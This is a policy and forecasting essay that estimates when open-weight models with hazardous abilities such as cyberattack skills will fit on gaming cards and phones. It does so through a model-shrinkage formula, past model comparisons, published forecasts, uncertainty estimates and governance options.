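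The lag for one device also doesn't determine the lag for another. In May 2025 an 8-billion-parameter model scored within a point of the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on all three tests that Epoch recorded for both. In that case, the step from a gaming card to a phone took four months. At a shrink rate of 3.5, it would take about 13 months. Both models were trained on outputs from versions of R1, and reasoning helps on these tests, so a fourfold reduction in four months is unlikely to be typical.

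### Whether hazardous abilities take longer

Most of the lags above come from general tests. The lag on consumer devices is probably longer for hazardous abilities, though the evidence is mixed for large open-weight models.

The lag may be longer than it appears on public tests, because models can be tuned to them. *How far behind are open models?* found that lags on private tests are nearly twice those on public ones. At that ratio, Epoch's seven months for a gaming card could be closer to 13, which is near the 12.4 months from LM Arena. The ratio comes from large models and could be higher for small ones, since Epoch thinks small models are more likely to be tuned.

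Serious misuse can also require long sequences of steps, on which open-weight models are further behind closed ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier on AISI's short tasks. On the simulated network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best closed model in cybersecurity when it came out. If open-weight models with hundreds of billions of parameters are further behind on long tasks, the gap may well grow more for models with 27 billion. Most tests in the consumer studies consist of single questions, so they wouldn't show this.

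Device speed adds to the problem. AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its short tasks and 100 million per run on the network. A laptop writing 40 tokens per second would need 17 hours to write 2.5 million tokens and about a month to write 100 million. These are upper estimates at that speed, because some of the tokens are text the agent reads, which a device processes faster, but repeated attempts would still take a long time.

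CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, with cybersecurity two months ahead of general ability. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3's stronger cybersecurity skills emerged during post-training, alongside large gains in programming. Since every developer wants small models that program well, cybersecurity skills may reach devices almost as fast as general ones. But Epoch's own data show a lag of four months in general ability and six to seven months in cybersecurity, so the question remains open. US restrictions on chips and distillation could lengthen either lag.

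There is even less evidence on biology. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cybersecurity results, and none of these studies measures a lag on a biological test. Because biology depends more on specialist facts, applying the 6 to 12 month lag for gaming cards to biological hazards is likely to give too early a date, unless someone trains a small model mainly on biology.

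## Combining the trends into a date

A measured lag describes abilities that have already reached consumer devices. For an ability that hasn't, a forecaster can start from the size of the model that has it now and calculate when shrinking models and growing devices will meet. The argument has four premises:

1. Some model has the ability, and its weights take up M0 gigabytes.
2. An open-weight model of about that size gains the same ability after L years.
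3. From then on, the size needed for the ability falls by a factor of g each year.
4. A device at a fixed price has Md gigabytes of usable memory, which grows by a factor of h each year.

After t years of shrinking, the ability needs M0 ÷ gᵗ gigabytes and the device has Md × hᵗ. The model first fits when the two are equal, so (g × h)ᵗ = M0 ÷ Md. Solving for t and adding L gives

> years until the ability runs locally = L + log(M0 ÷ Md) ÷ log(g × h)

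Based on the evidence in earlier sections, L is usually between three months and a year, g is probably 3 to 4 but could be from 2 to 10, and h is between 1 and 1.2.

A size comparison has to use the same precision for both models. Willison (2026), in *166 posts tagged “local-llms”*, lists Alibaba's Qwen3.5 397B at 807 GB and the newer Qwen3.6 27B at 55.6 GB as published, or 16.8 GB after quantization. At equal precision, the newer model is 14.5 times smaller. Dividing 807 by 16.8 gives 48, but the extra factor of 3.3 comes from rounding the weights. Including that factor in g would extrapolate a one-time gain.

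### A worked example

Suppose an open-weight model with a hazardous ability takes up 1,000 GB, or about 1.8 trillion parameters at 4 bits. It would be larger than GLM-5.2, which needs about 420 GB for the 753 billion parameters listed on Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2* page, and smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which needs 1,700 GB. The example leaves out L, so time is counted from the release of the weights. It also sets h to 1, so the devices are the ones on sale today.

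To fit on a 24 GB card, the model has to shrink by a factor of 41.7. The base-10 logarithm of 41.7 is 1.62 and the logarithm of 10 is 1, so this takes 1.6 years at g = 10. The logarithm of 3 is 0.477, so it takes 1.62 ÷ 0.477 = 3.4 years at g = 3.

| Device and memory | g = 10 | g = 3.5 | g = 3 | g = 10 for one year, then 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming card, 24 GB | 1.6 years | 3.0 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
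| Phone, 6 GB usable | 2.2 years | 4.1 | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| Microcontroller, 8 MB | 5.1 years | 9.4 | 10.7 | 9.6 |

The last column accounts for evidence that the model size needed for an ability falls fastest just after the ability first appears. That column may be the most realistic of the four for the card and the phone.

Better hardware changes these dates very little. If phone memory grows 15% a year, the slow phone case falls from 4.7 years to 4.1, or to 4.2 if the memory shortage delays that growth by a year. The formula multiplies g by h, so 15% growth in memory has the same effect as raising g from 3 to 3.45, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in g.

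But for abilities that depend on stored facts, hardware growth matters a lot. Li's measurements of factual recall implied a shrink rate of only about 1.3. At that rate, the card takes 14 years and the phone 19.5. If memory also grows 15% a year, the phone takes 12.7. A model that can look facts up may run on these devices sooner, but a forecaster who expects knowledge to be the bottleneck needs a good estimate of h as well as g.

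The formula takes the logarithm of the memory figures, so errors in them have a limited effect on the date. For example, a 24 GB card has roughly 15 GB left for the weights after Epoch AI's allowances for context and software. Using 15 GB instead of 24 GB adds 0.2 years at g = 10 and 0.4 years at g = 3. Doubling M0 adds 0.3 and 0.6 years, respectively.

### Why the microcontroller figures are wrong

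The microcontroller row follows from the formula but is not credible, because it assumes that g holds while a model shrinks 125,000-fold, from 1.8 trillion parameters to about 14 million. The comparisons behind the estimates of g cover much smaller reductions and mostly end in models with billions of parameters.

The formula also has no minimum model size. If models stopped shrinking at the size of VibeThinker-1.5B, about 0.8 GB at 4 bits, the dates for the card and the phone would stay the same, because both have more memory than that. The microcontroller's memory would have to grow a hundredfold, which would take 28 years at 18% a year, the growth rate of one popular line of chips.

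The true minimum may be lower than 0.8 GB, and it probably differs between abilities. Either way, the range of 5 to 11 years is the result of a calculation with logarithms, not a forecast.

### Objections to the premises

The starting size is often unknown or misleading. Developers of closed models rarely publish it, and even for open-weight models it depends on which one the forecaster picks. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* gives both gpt-oss-120B and GLM-4.6 a score of 33, but gpt-oss-120B takes 63 GB, while GLM-4.6 takes about 110 GB even when compressed to a mixture of roughly 2 bits and higher precision. Starting from GLM-4.6 makes the forecast at least five months later at g = 3.5. M0 should be the size of the smallest model that has the ability at the time. The first model anyone notices is usually larger, so using its size makes the forecast date too late.

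An open-weight version may also take much longer than past lags suggest, or never come. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* predicts that closed models will advance in directions open models are unlikely to follow. Developers could build strong programming models from public code, but training is moving into fields such as law and healthcare, where the material isn't on the public web. Among hazards, this objection is strongest for laboratory biology, where much of the useful data is private, and weakest for cyberattacks, which use programming skills that every developer wants its models to have. If someone stole a closed model's weights, L would fall to zero, but M0 would be that model's full size.

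In practice, waiting and shrinking overlap, because developers are already training smaller models before the first large open-weight model is released. The formula treats them as consecutive stages, so adding the whole of L can make the date a few months too late.

The weakest of the four assumptions is that g is constant. The rate differs between abilities and seems to fall over time, and model size must eventually reach a minimum. A forecaster can use different rates for different years, as in the last column of the table, but then has to guess when the slowdown comes.

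The figure for device memory also depends on whether it includes the computer's main memory or only the graphics card's. In a post that ℏεsam (2026) shared in August, Yuchen Jin describes a gaming PC with an RTX 5090 that runs the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Flash at about 24 tokens per second. At 4 bits this model takes up around 150 GB, five times what the card can hold, so most of it must sit in main memory. Whether "a gaming PC" means 30 GB or 150 GB changes the date by almost 1.3 years at g = 3.5, which is more than several years of growth in h would change it.

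Finally, the formula tests only whether a model fits, not how fast it runs. Qwen3.8 27B, which Alibaba released in August 2026, reasons at great length. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* page reports 28.8 minutes per task at 64 tokens per second, or about 110,000 tokens. Willison measured around 25 tokens per second on a laptop for the previous model of the same size. At that speed, each task would take about an hour and a quarter, which is slow but would rarely stop a patient user.

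### Testing the formula on past models

Any pair of models in which a smaller, later one matches a larger, earlier one gives an estimate of g:

> g = (larger size ÷ smaller size)^(1 ÷ years between them)

By file size, the step from gpt-oss-120B (63 GB) to Qwen3.6 27B (15 GB) gives a g of about 7.5, or 6.4 with Willison's 16.8 GB version of Qwen3.6 27B. The true rate for this pair could be higher, because the newer model scored 46 against 33 and a smaller one might have been enough to match the old score. It could also be lower, since gpt-oss-120B may not have been the smallest model able to score 33 in 2025.

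The table shows the results of the same calculation for other pairs, using parameter counts except in the gpt-oss-120B row. The fourth column gives the time the formula would have predicted at g = 3.5.

| Earlier, larger model | Later, smaller model | Size ratio | Months at g = 3.5 | Actual months | Implied g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.5 | 4 | 5 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Qwen3.6 27B | 15 | 26 | 21 | 4.7 |
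| gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3.6 27B | 4.2 | 14 | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | phi-4 | 2.2 | 8 | 3 | 29 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Gemma 2 27B | 67 | 40 | 12 | 60 |
| GLM-5.2 | Qwen3.8 27B | 28 | 32 | 2 | over 100 million |

The pair ending in Microsoft's phi-4 implies a rate eleven times that of the slowest pair, even though both come from Epoch AI's data and use the same version of the Artificial Analysis index. Over a few months, the measured rate depends mostly on when particular companies happened to release models.

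The last row shows how badly the method can go wrong, since it implies that models shrink an implausible hundred-millionfold a year. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, notes that the Qwen model came within one point of GLM-5.2, which Artificial Analysis (2026) had tested in June. But GLM-5.2 was much larger than it needed to be for that score, so the comparison exaggerates the rate. The GPT-4 row has the same problem.

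The pair of Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen3.6 27B is probably the most informative because it covers the longest period. Osman (2026) compares the two models in *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk at an engineering conference, but doesn't name a test. Qwen3.6 27B is also likely to be much more capable than Llama 3.1 405B, which would make 4.7 an underestimate.

The newest version of the Artificial Analysis index is harder and gives a similar figure. gpt-oss-120B scores 4 points on it, and Qwen3.8 27B scores 20. The models are about a year apart and differ in size by a factor of 4.3, so the size needed for a given score fell by a factor of at least 4.2 per year. Because the smaller model also leads on the new test, it is less likely that Alibaba merely tuned its models to the old one.

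Easy tests can produce very high rates. The investor Tunguz reports that the model size needed to match GPT-4o on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, fell 450-fold over the 23 months ending when Google's Gemma 4 E4B reached that level on a phone. This implies a g of 24. But OpenAI has never published GPT-4o's size, and the starting figure may be for the older GPT-4 instead. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, which is 450 times the 4 billion in the Gemma model's name.

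In five of the six pairs in the table, the smaller model arrived sooner than the formula predicts at g = 3.5. Part of this is selection, since people write about small models that do surprisingly well and not about the months when no small model caught up. The comparisons also use general tests, and the smaller model doesn't win on all of them. According to the talk's published summary, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 397B still beats its newer Qwen3.6 27B on several tests of knowledge and reasoning, although the newer model is better at programming. Even so, 3.5 looks cautious for skills that developers train hard, and a forecaster who uses it should expect to predict dates that are too late more often than too early.

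### Published forecasts

Several people have published dates or rates for local models. Few state all four inputs, but the formula can be solved for the shrink rate each forecast requires.

*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) combines its density law with Moore's law. In this version of the paper, density doubles every 3.3 months, so g is 12.4. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, h is 1.41. The effective model size that a chip of a given price can run then grows about 17.5-fold a year, or doubles every 2.9 months.

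Both inputs are above the plausible ranges for g and h, and most of the error comes from the density figure. In the worked example, these rates put the ability on a phone after 1.8 years. Setting h to 1 increases the delay only to 2.0 years, but also lowering g to 3.5 increases it to 4.1 years.

Osman predicts "GLM 5.2 class intelligence" on a single RTX 5090 within about 18 months, by late 2027. GLM-5.2's weights are already public, so L is zero, and the card is already on sale, so h is 1. With 27 GB available for weights, the model has to shrink about 15-fold in 18 months, which requires a g of about 6. Osman calls the date conservative, and under the density law he cites, that shrinkage would take only 14 months. On the Artificial Analysis index, Qwen3.8 27B fell one point short of the target in August 2026, more than a year before the predicted date. Osman never says which test counts,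 so it's unclear whether he would accept that result.

In *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029* (June 2026), Pateder forecasts when a model at the level of Claude Fable 5 will run on an ordinary MacBook Air. Pateder assumes that open-weight models are about four months behind and that laptops don't improve. Pateder considers the second assumption conservative, but adds that matching Fable 5 in real use could take 6 to 12 months longer than matching it on benchmarks.

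Anthropic hasn't published Fable 5's size, but Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched the slightly newer Fable 5.1 in November 2026, is a reasonable stand-in. A 16 GB laptop can spare about 10 GB for weights, so Kimi's 1.7 TB would have to shrink 170-fold. Reaching that size by the start of 2029 would require a g of about 11, just above the defensible range, while reaching it by the end of 2029 would require about 5. A forecast of "by 2029" is therefore aggressive if it means the start of the year, but fairly ordinary if it means the end.

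Jin expects a gaming PC to run "Fable 5-class intelligence locally at decent speed" by the end of 2027. With Kimi K3.1 Pro again as the starting point, this requires a g of about 8 if the PC can use 150 GB of memory, as in Jin's own example, and about 35 if the whole model has to fit on the graphics card. In a comment on Jin's post, ℏεsam predicts that Mythos-level models will run on a Raspberry Pi by 2027, which would require a g of nearly 70. The comment reads like a joke but isn't marked as one.

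The blogger solresol forecasts dates by adding up lags instead of estimating model sizes. The blogger estimates that open-weight models match the frontier after 4 to 8 months, that consumer graphics cards can run models that capable 10 to 20 months later, and that ordinary office desktops can run them about 12 months after that. Solresol expected other large developers to match Mythos at the end of 2026. Counting from then, a Mythos-class model would run on a consumer card in 2028 or possibly 2029. Equivalents of Fable 5 would reach office computers in late 2029.

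Adding lags avoids the problem of unknown starting sizes, but it leaves the assumed rate of shrinking unstated. For the worked example's 1,000 GB model to reach a 24 GB card in 10 to 20 months, g × h would have to be between about 9 and 90. Either solresol expects very fast shrinking or the relevant models are smaller than 1,000 GB. Several of the lags are guesses, including one justified with "it feels about right", and solresol admits to a poor forecasting record.

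| Forecast | Ability, device and date | L | h | g needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | any ability, chip of fixed price | not used | 1.41 | 12.4 (their own rate) |
| Osman | GLM-5.2, 32 GB card, late 2027 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Pateder | Fable 5, MacBook Air, by 2029 | 4 months | 1 | 5 to 11 |
| Jin | Fable 5, gaming PC, end of 2027 | not stated | not stated | 8 (150 GB) or 35 (card alone) |
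| solresol | Mythos, consumer card, 2028 to 2029 | 4 to 8 months | included in the lag | about 9 to 90 |

All of these forecasts imply a rate above 3.5. Most come from enthusiasts for local models, and Osman runs a company that helps people use them, so the forecasts are probably somewhat optimistic. But most of the pairs of past models also gave rates above 3.5.

A more extreme forecast, jhammant's *The LLM Time Machine*, has almost no lag. It predicts that local models on a 128 GB machine will match closed ones on every standard benchmark by April 2028, and that they will score above 90 on both MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond a year earlier. Local models could match closed ones on these tests without being equally capable, because scores no longer separate good models once all of them are near the top.

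An older forecast, CNAS's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), underestimated how quickly other developers would catch up with the frontier. It projected that developers cut off from better chips would train models matching the former frontier two to three years later, and that the cost of training to a fixed level would fall about 1,000-fold in five years, or fourfold a year. By 2026 the best Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Chinese developers had more access to advanced chips than the projection assumed. The projection also concerned training, so it corresponds to L and not to the time a model then takes to reach a device.

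### A date for GLM-5.3's abilities

GLM-5.3 is the best current starting point for a forecast about cyberattacks. Its weights have been public since late August 2026, so L is zero. The table uses both disputed figures for the model's size at 4 bits, about 180 GB and 410 GB. The devices are an RTX 5090 with 27 GB free for weights and a phone with 5.4 GB free. The value of h is 1.

| Device | Parameters in GLM-5.3 | g = 10 | g = 3.5 | g = 2 |
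|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 320 billion | mid-2027 | early 2028 | mid-2029 |
| RTX 5090 | 744 billion | late 2027 | late 2028 | mid-2030 |
| Phone | 320 billion | early 2028 | mid-2029 | late 2031 |
| Phone | 744 billion | mid-2028 | early 2030 | late 2032 |

The central estimates are 2028 for the gaming card and 2029 to 2030 for the phone. An earlier date is more likely than a later one for the parts of an attack that depend mainly on programming. In June 2026, the same calculation would have predicted that a model running on the RTX 5090 would match GLM-5.2 in the second half of 2028, but one nearly matched it on a general index in August 2026. A general index doesn't measure hacking, however, and in October GLM-5.3 still led every other open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index.

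These dates apply to current capabilities. GLM-5.3 can build working exploits but only occasionally completes a long attack. A forecast for a model that completes long attacks reliably has to start from a stronger model, probably a closed one, so it needs an L greater than zero and a guess at M0.

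## How uncertain the dates are, and how to act on them

GLM-5.3's abilities could reach phones anytime between early 2028 and late 2032, depending mostly on the shrink rate. A range that wide is hard to plan around without some idea of how likely the early dates are.

### How far cost forecasts miss

Older technologies are the best place to learn about forecast errors, because the outcomes are known. Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, which means that it changes each year by a steady amount plus a random shock:

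> log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + shock

The shocks don't cancel out. A bad year raises the starting point for every later year, so errors build up even for a forecaster who knows the drift exactly. If K is the typical size of one shock, t years of shocks have a variance of K² × t. The forecaster also has to estimate the drift from m past yearly changes. That estimate has a variance of K² ÷ m, and projecting it t years ahead multiplies the variance by t². Together,

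> error variance = K² × (t + t²/m)

For a forecast five years ahead, the part in brackets is 13.3 with 3 years of data and 5.8 with 30. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it is about 50% larger with 3 years of data than with 30.

This comparison understates the disadvantage of a short record, because it assumes that the forecaster knows K. A forecaster who must estimate K from the same data has to multiply the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K², by (m − 1) ÷ (m − 3). With 30 years of data, that adds 7%. With 3 years, the divisor is zero, so the formula gives no usable error bar. The DRAM price data cover decades, while the density law's data cover just over two years.

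Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by using past data to forecast costs that were already known. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen, and used six years of data at a time to make 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because a year of unusually fast or slow cost decline tends to be followed by another like it. The model fit once they added this tendency. At the longest horizons costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast, though few records were long enough to test this.

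Real forecasters would probably have done worse. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear power, whose cost rose, and forecasters at the time could not have known to leave it out.

Lafond and colleagues ran the same kind of test on experience curves, using 51 technologies. Wright's law again beat Moore's law only slightly, even though they used the true future production, which a real forecaster would have to guess. Their examples also come from published studies of experience curves, so the sample probably favors technologies that follow one. So choosing the better law would not narrow a hardware forecast much.

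For DRAM, the formula with clustered shocks gives a typical five-year error of a factor of 3.3 in either direction. At g = 3.5, an error that large in device memory moves the date by less than a year.

Model size is harder to forecast. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are also noisier, with K roughly three-quarters of the yearly drift. If that held at g = 3.5, which is faster than anything in their data, K would be nearly 1. A four-year forecast from three years of data would then typically miss by a factor of 19 in size, or well over two years in the date. The analogy is loose because prices can rise again, while the smallest model with an ability stays available once it is published. Even so, a forecast of "four years, give or take two" is about as precise as the record allows.

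### From a range of rates to a range of dates

Anson Ho's best guess for Epoch AI is that the yearly fall in training computation is a factor of 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Under the square-root rule, that interval means models shrink by a factor of 1.4 to 7.1 each year. In the worked example, shrinking a 1,000 GB model to fit into a phone's 6 GB would take 2.6 years at the fastest rate, 4.4 years at his best guess, and almost 15 years at the slowest.

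The fast end is less than two years before the central date, and the slow end is more than ten years after it. The range is skewed because the formula for the wait divides by the logarithm of the rate, g. Doubling that logarithm halves the wait, which saves at most a few years, but halving it doubles the wait, and the wait grows without limit as g approaches 1. An average date is misleading because a few very slow cases dominate it.

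Giving the probability that a model will fit by a given year avoids this problem. Farmer and Lafond calculated this kind of probability for solar panels, whose cost was falling about 10% a year, and an imaginary rival that cost a third as much and wasn't improving. The two costs were most likely to cross after about 11 years. Making the rival's price noisier left that date unchanged but spread the probability over more years. For local models, the model size needed for a given ability corresponds to the falling cost of solar panels, and the device's memory corresponds to the rival's flat cost.

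The table applies this to GLM-5.3. It treats Ho's interval as the middle 80% of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which fits because 10 is five times 2 and 50 is five times 10. It weights the two reported sizes of GLM-5.3 equally and assumes that device memory doesn't grow.

| By the end of | RTX 5090 | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 1% |
| 2028 | 60% | 20% |
| 2029 | 75% | 50% |
| 2030 | 85% | 65% |

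The chance that a gaming card can run such a model triples during 2028, so "by 2028" and "by 2029" are very different claims. The last 15% of the probability extends far into the 2030s.

These percentages are only as reliable as Ho's interval, and he calls the evidence behind it shoddy. The slow end of the interval looks too slow for skills that developers train hard, since most of the past pairs of models implied rates above 3.5. The evidence on shrink rates supports a range of 2 to 10, which gives 2.2 to 7.4 years for the phone in the worked example. But Ho's figures describe general ability, so if long cyberattacks depend on something that small models acquire late, every number in the table is too high.

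### Breaks in the trend

A bell curve around a steady rate leaves out events that change the rate or stop the releases. The next table gives rough estimates of the effects of several such events for the phone in the worked example, which takes 4.1 years at g = 3.5.

| Break | Assumed change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese developers stop publishing weights | best open models trail by 175 days instead of 64 | 4 months later |
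| Chinese developers lose access to rented chips | a major release every 12 months instead of every 6 | 3 months later, on average |
| Closed developers block distillation | g falls from 3.5 to 3 | 7 months later |
| Memory shortage | device memory grows 15% a year, but only after two years | 2 months later than with steady growth |
| Shrinking gets harder | g falls to 2 after the first tenfold reduction | 22 months later |
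| AI speeds up AI research | g rises from 3.5 to 12 | 2 years earlier |

The assumptions are guesses, so only the order of magnitude means much. The two largest effects come from changes in the shrink rate itself.

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*), so a decision in Beijing to restrict releases could remove much of the supply. Observers have speculated about such a decision since DeepSeek published a strong reasoning model in January 2025, but the releases have continued (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for both open source and "security and controllability", which is consistent with either a crackdown or continued releases. Webster thinks China hasn't yet decided how to balance openness and control. Some analysts expect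 a decision soon (Shen, 2026, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*).

The four-month figure in the table is based on the assumption that American developers will keep publishing models. Amazon's Ergo lagged by 175 days at its release, and Kimi K3.1 Pro by 64. If everybody stopped publishing, the delay could be years, and the date would depend mainly on theft. But no ban can recall what people have already downloaded. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) makes this point about export controls, which can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. GLM-5.3 has already been published, so restrictions on publication can't contain it. A ban would still somewhat delay the date when a phone can run a model with GLM-5.3's abilities, because the companies that train the best small models would no longer release them.

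US policy could slow Chinese developers without stopping them. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, Zhou (2026) found in mid-October that the government had not put these developers on its trade blacklist over distillation and had no comprehensive policy on it. Companies have acted on their own. Anthropic now prevents users from editing a conversation's history, because such edits can be used to extract the model's reasoning, and has strengthened the isolation between its models.

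Such measures probably matter more for small models than limits on renting advanced chips do, because a 27-billion-parameter model needs relatively little computation to train but gains a lot from a good teacher. But the teacher doesn't have to be American or closed. Anybody can distill from GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro on their own machines, where no company can watch, so the table lowers g only to 3.

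The memory shortage has little effect on the date for a fixed device, but it delays the date for a fixed budget. At September 2026 prices, a dollar bought 60% less graphics memory than at the RTX 5090's launch, equivalent to losing about nine months of progress in shrinking models.

Of the possible breaks in the trend, a limit on how far models can shrink is the most likely to make a forecast completely wrong. A slowdown delays the date by a couple of years, but if the minimum size exceeds the device's memory, the model never fits. Extrapolating a steady rate would give no warning of this. The risk is small for a gaming card and larger for a phone if the ability depends on many facts, and for a microcontroller it is the likely outcome.

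AI systems that do AI research could produce an error just as large in the other direction. Better systems would find better methods, which would produce still better systems. This loop speeds up by itself if each doubling of research effort more than doubles efficiency, and otherwise dies down. Published estimates of that return fall both above and below this threshold. Ho notes that several assume efficiency gains of only 3 times a year, and that using his figure of 10 would raise those estimates severalfold.

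Ho nonetheless leans against an explosive acceleration. Much past progress came from methods that help only in very large training runs, so researchers might get stuck without more computation, though better training data may not face that bottleneck. He puts about a 15% chance on a gain of five orders of magnitude within a year. By the square-root rule, that would shrink models about 300-fold, enough to move the worked example's model from a server to a phone in under a year. The rule almost certainly fails over so large a jump, but a forecast that rules out dates before the fast end of Ho's interval is overconfident.

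### How earlier AI forecasts did

Forecasters have mostly underestimated recent AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions by several groups. The general public and people with strong records in geopolitical forecasting did worst. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

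| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (geopolitical forecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

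On both tests, Todd's forecast was higher than most people's. The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors, and both apply to forecasts of local models. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also read test scores on the wrong scale. Going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so progress looks slow at low scores until shortly before they rise quickly. A small model that completes one simulated attack in 50 may be closer to being dangerous than its 2%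 score makes it seem.

This record is a reason to move dates earlier, but by less than the table implies. All the forecasts cover the same 18 months, so one unexpected acceleration could account for most of the misses. They also predict when an ability will first appear in the best models, not how fast the model size needed for it will fall. If an ability arrives early in an enormous model, that size has to fall further before the ability fits on a phone.

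When forecasters predicted effects outside of tests, they were either much more accurate or overestimated the effects. Todd and most others correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, forecasters greatly overestimated how much language models would help novices. People seem to expect models to reach a given test score later than they do, and to overestimate what a model with that score will let a novice do.

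### Why running is harder to control than training

A government that found these dates alarming could try to stop the models from being trained, stop people from running them, or prepare for their use. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that only controlling training is likely to work.

He argues that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, gathered in data centers that governments can find, but the finished model runs on a small cluster. Containing a dangerous model after training would therefore mean monitoring every small group of chips able to run it. Once the model fits on a gaming card, that would include ordinary people's computers. Puri's simulations suggest that limits on such hardware would affect ordinary users before attackers.

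Deleting the model doesn't solve the problem, because a developer could destroy every copy and still have no way to prove it to a rival country. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap drive, and ordinary training leaves copies and saved checkpoints on many machines.

Barnett therefore proposes a limit on the computation used in training, backed by international inspection. Governments would move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that makes training more efficient. He lists 15 developments that could make this harder and rates how reversible each is. Countries can reverse a refusal to allow inspections, but he rates better algorithms and published weights as almost impossible to undo.

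Algorithmic progress means the plan can work only for a limited time. At Ho's tenfold yearly gain, a compute threshold that covers models with a given ability today would have to fall a thousandfold in three years to keep covering them. Eventually a single consumer card could train such a model, and Barnett concedes that control based on computation would then fail. A card that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second performs about 3 × 10²¹ in a year. If a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train now, the card could train a model of equal ability in a year after about four and a half years of tenfold yearly gains, or nine years of threefold gains. This estimate ignores memory and assumes that small training runs gain as much as large ones, so the real time is probably longer.

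Nobody knows in advance which chip sale or model will make control impossible. Barnett concludes that governments should act early on measures that impose little burden now, such as tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, and requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities. Politics is the weak point, because the full plan requires the United States and China to accept intrusive inspections, which he admits their leaders are unlikely to do today. He cites the nuclear arms treaties as a precedent, but chips are harder to count than missile silos.

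### Preparing defenses instead

The main alternative to limiting training is to accept that capable models will spread and try to make their misuse less damaging, which supporters call defensive acceleration. One advantage is that a country can start alone, without inspecting others. Another is that patching software and screening orders for dangerous biological materials help against attackers using any model, including one trained in secret, and are useful even if the forecast is wrong by five years.

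Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are pessimistic about this approach because some technologies, above all biological weapons, look much easier to use than to defend against. They judge the risk of misuse to be high if governments leave AI development mostly alone and low under a worldwide halt. They favor the halt but acknowledge that it would be difficult to implement, would slow the benefits of AI, and isn't a complete strategy.

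The disagreement is narrower for consumer devices than for AI as a whole, because the right answer depends largely on whether the weights are already public. Weights with GLM-5.3's abilities are already public, so limits on training can't take them back and defenses are the main option left. The decision whether to publish the weights of a model that could significantly help a novice make a biological weapon has not yet been made, and stopping publication would do more than any defense now available. A government could sensibly block that release while leaving most open-weight releases alone.

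Hedlin instead proposes that the United States make safer open-weight models a national priority. This might reduce dependence on Chinese models, but it would do little to prevent deliberate misuse, since an attacker can strip out the safeguards or choose a less careful developer's model.

### Too early or too late

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

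A simple calculation shows how the forecast bears on this. Suppose that a defense costs a certain amount for each year it is ready before anybody needs it, and that each year of being late costs some larger amount in harm. Waiting a little longer saves money if the ability hasn't arrived and causes harm if it has. The two balance when

> chance that the ability has arrived = cost of a year early ÷ (cost of a year early + cost of a year late)

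If finishing a defense a year late is as bad as finishing it a year early, it should be ready by the median date, when there is a 50% chance that the capability has arrived. If a year late is nine times as bad, it should be ready when that chance is 10%. Depending on the model's true size, the 50% date for GLM-5.3's abilities on an RTX 5090 is between April 2028 and January 2029, and the 10% date is between August 2027 and January 2028. A defense that takes two years to build would already be behind schedule for the 10% date.

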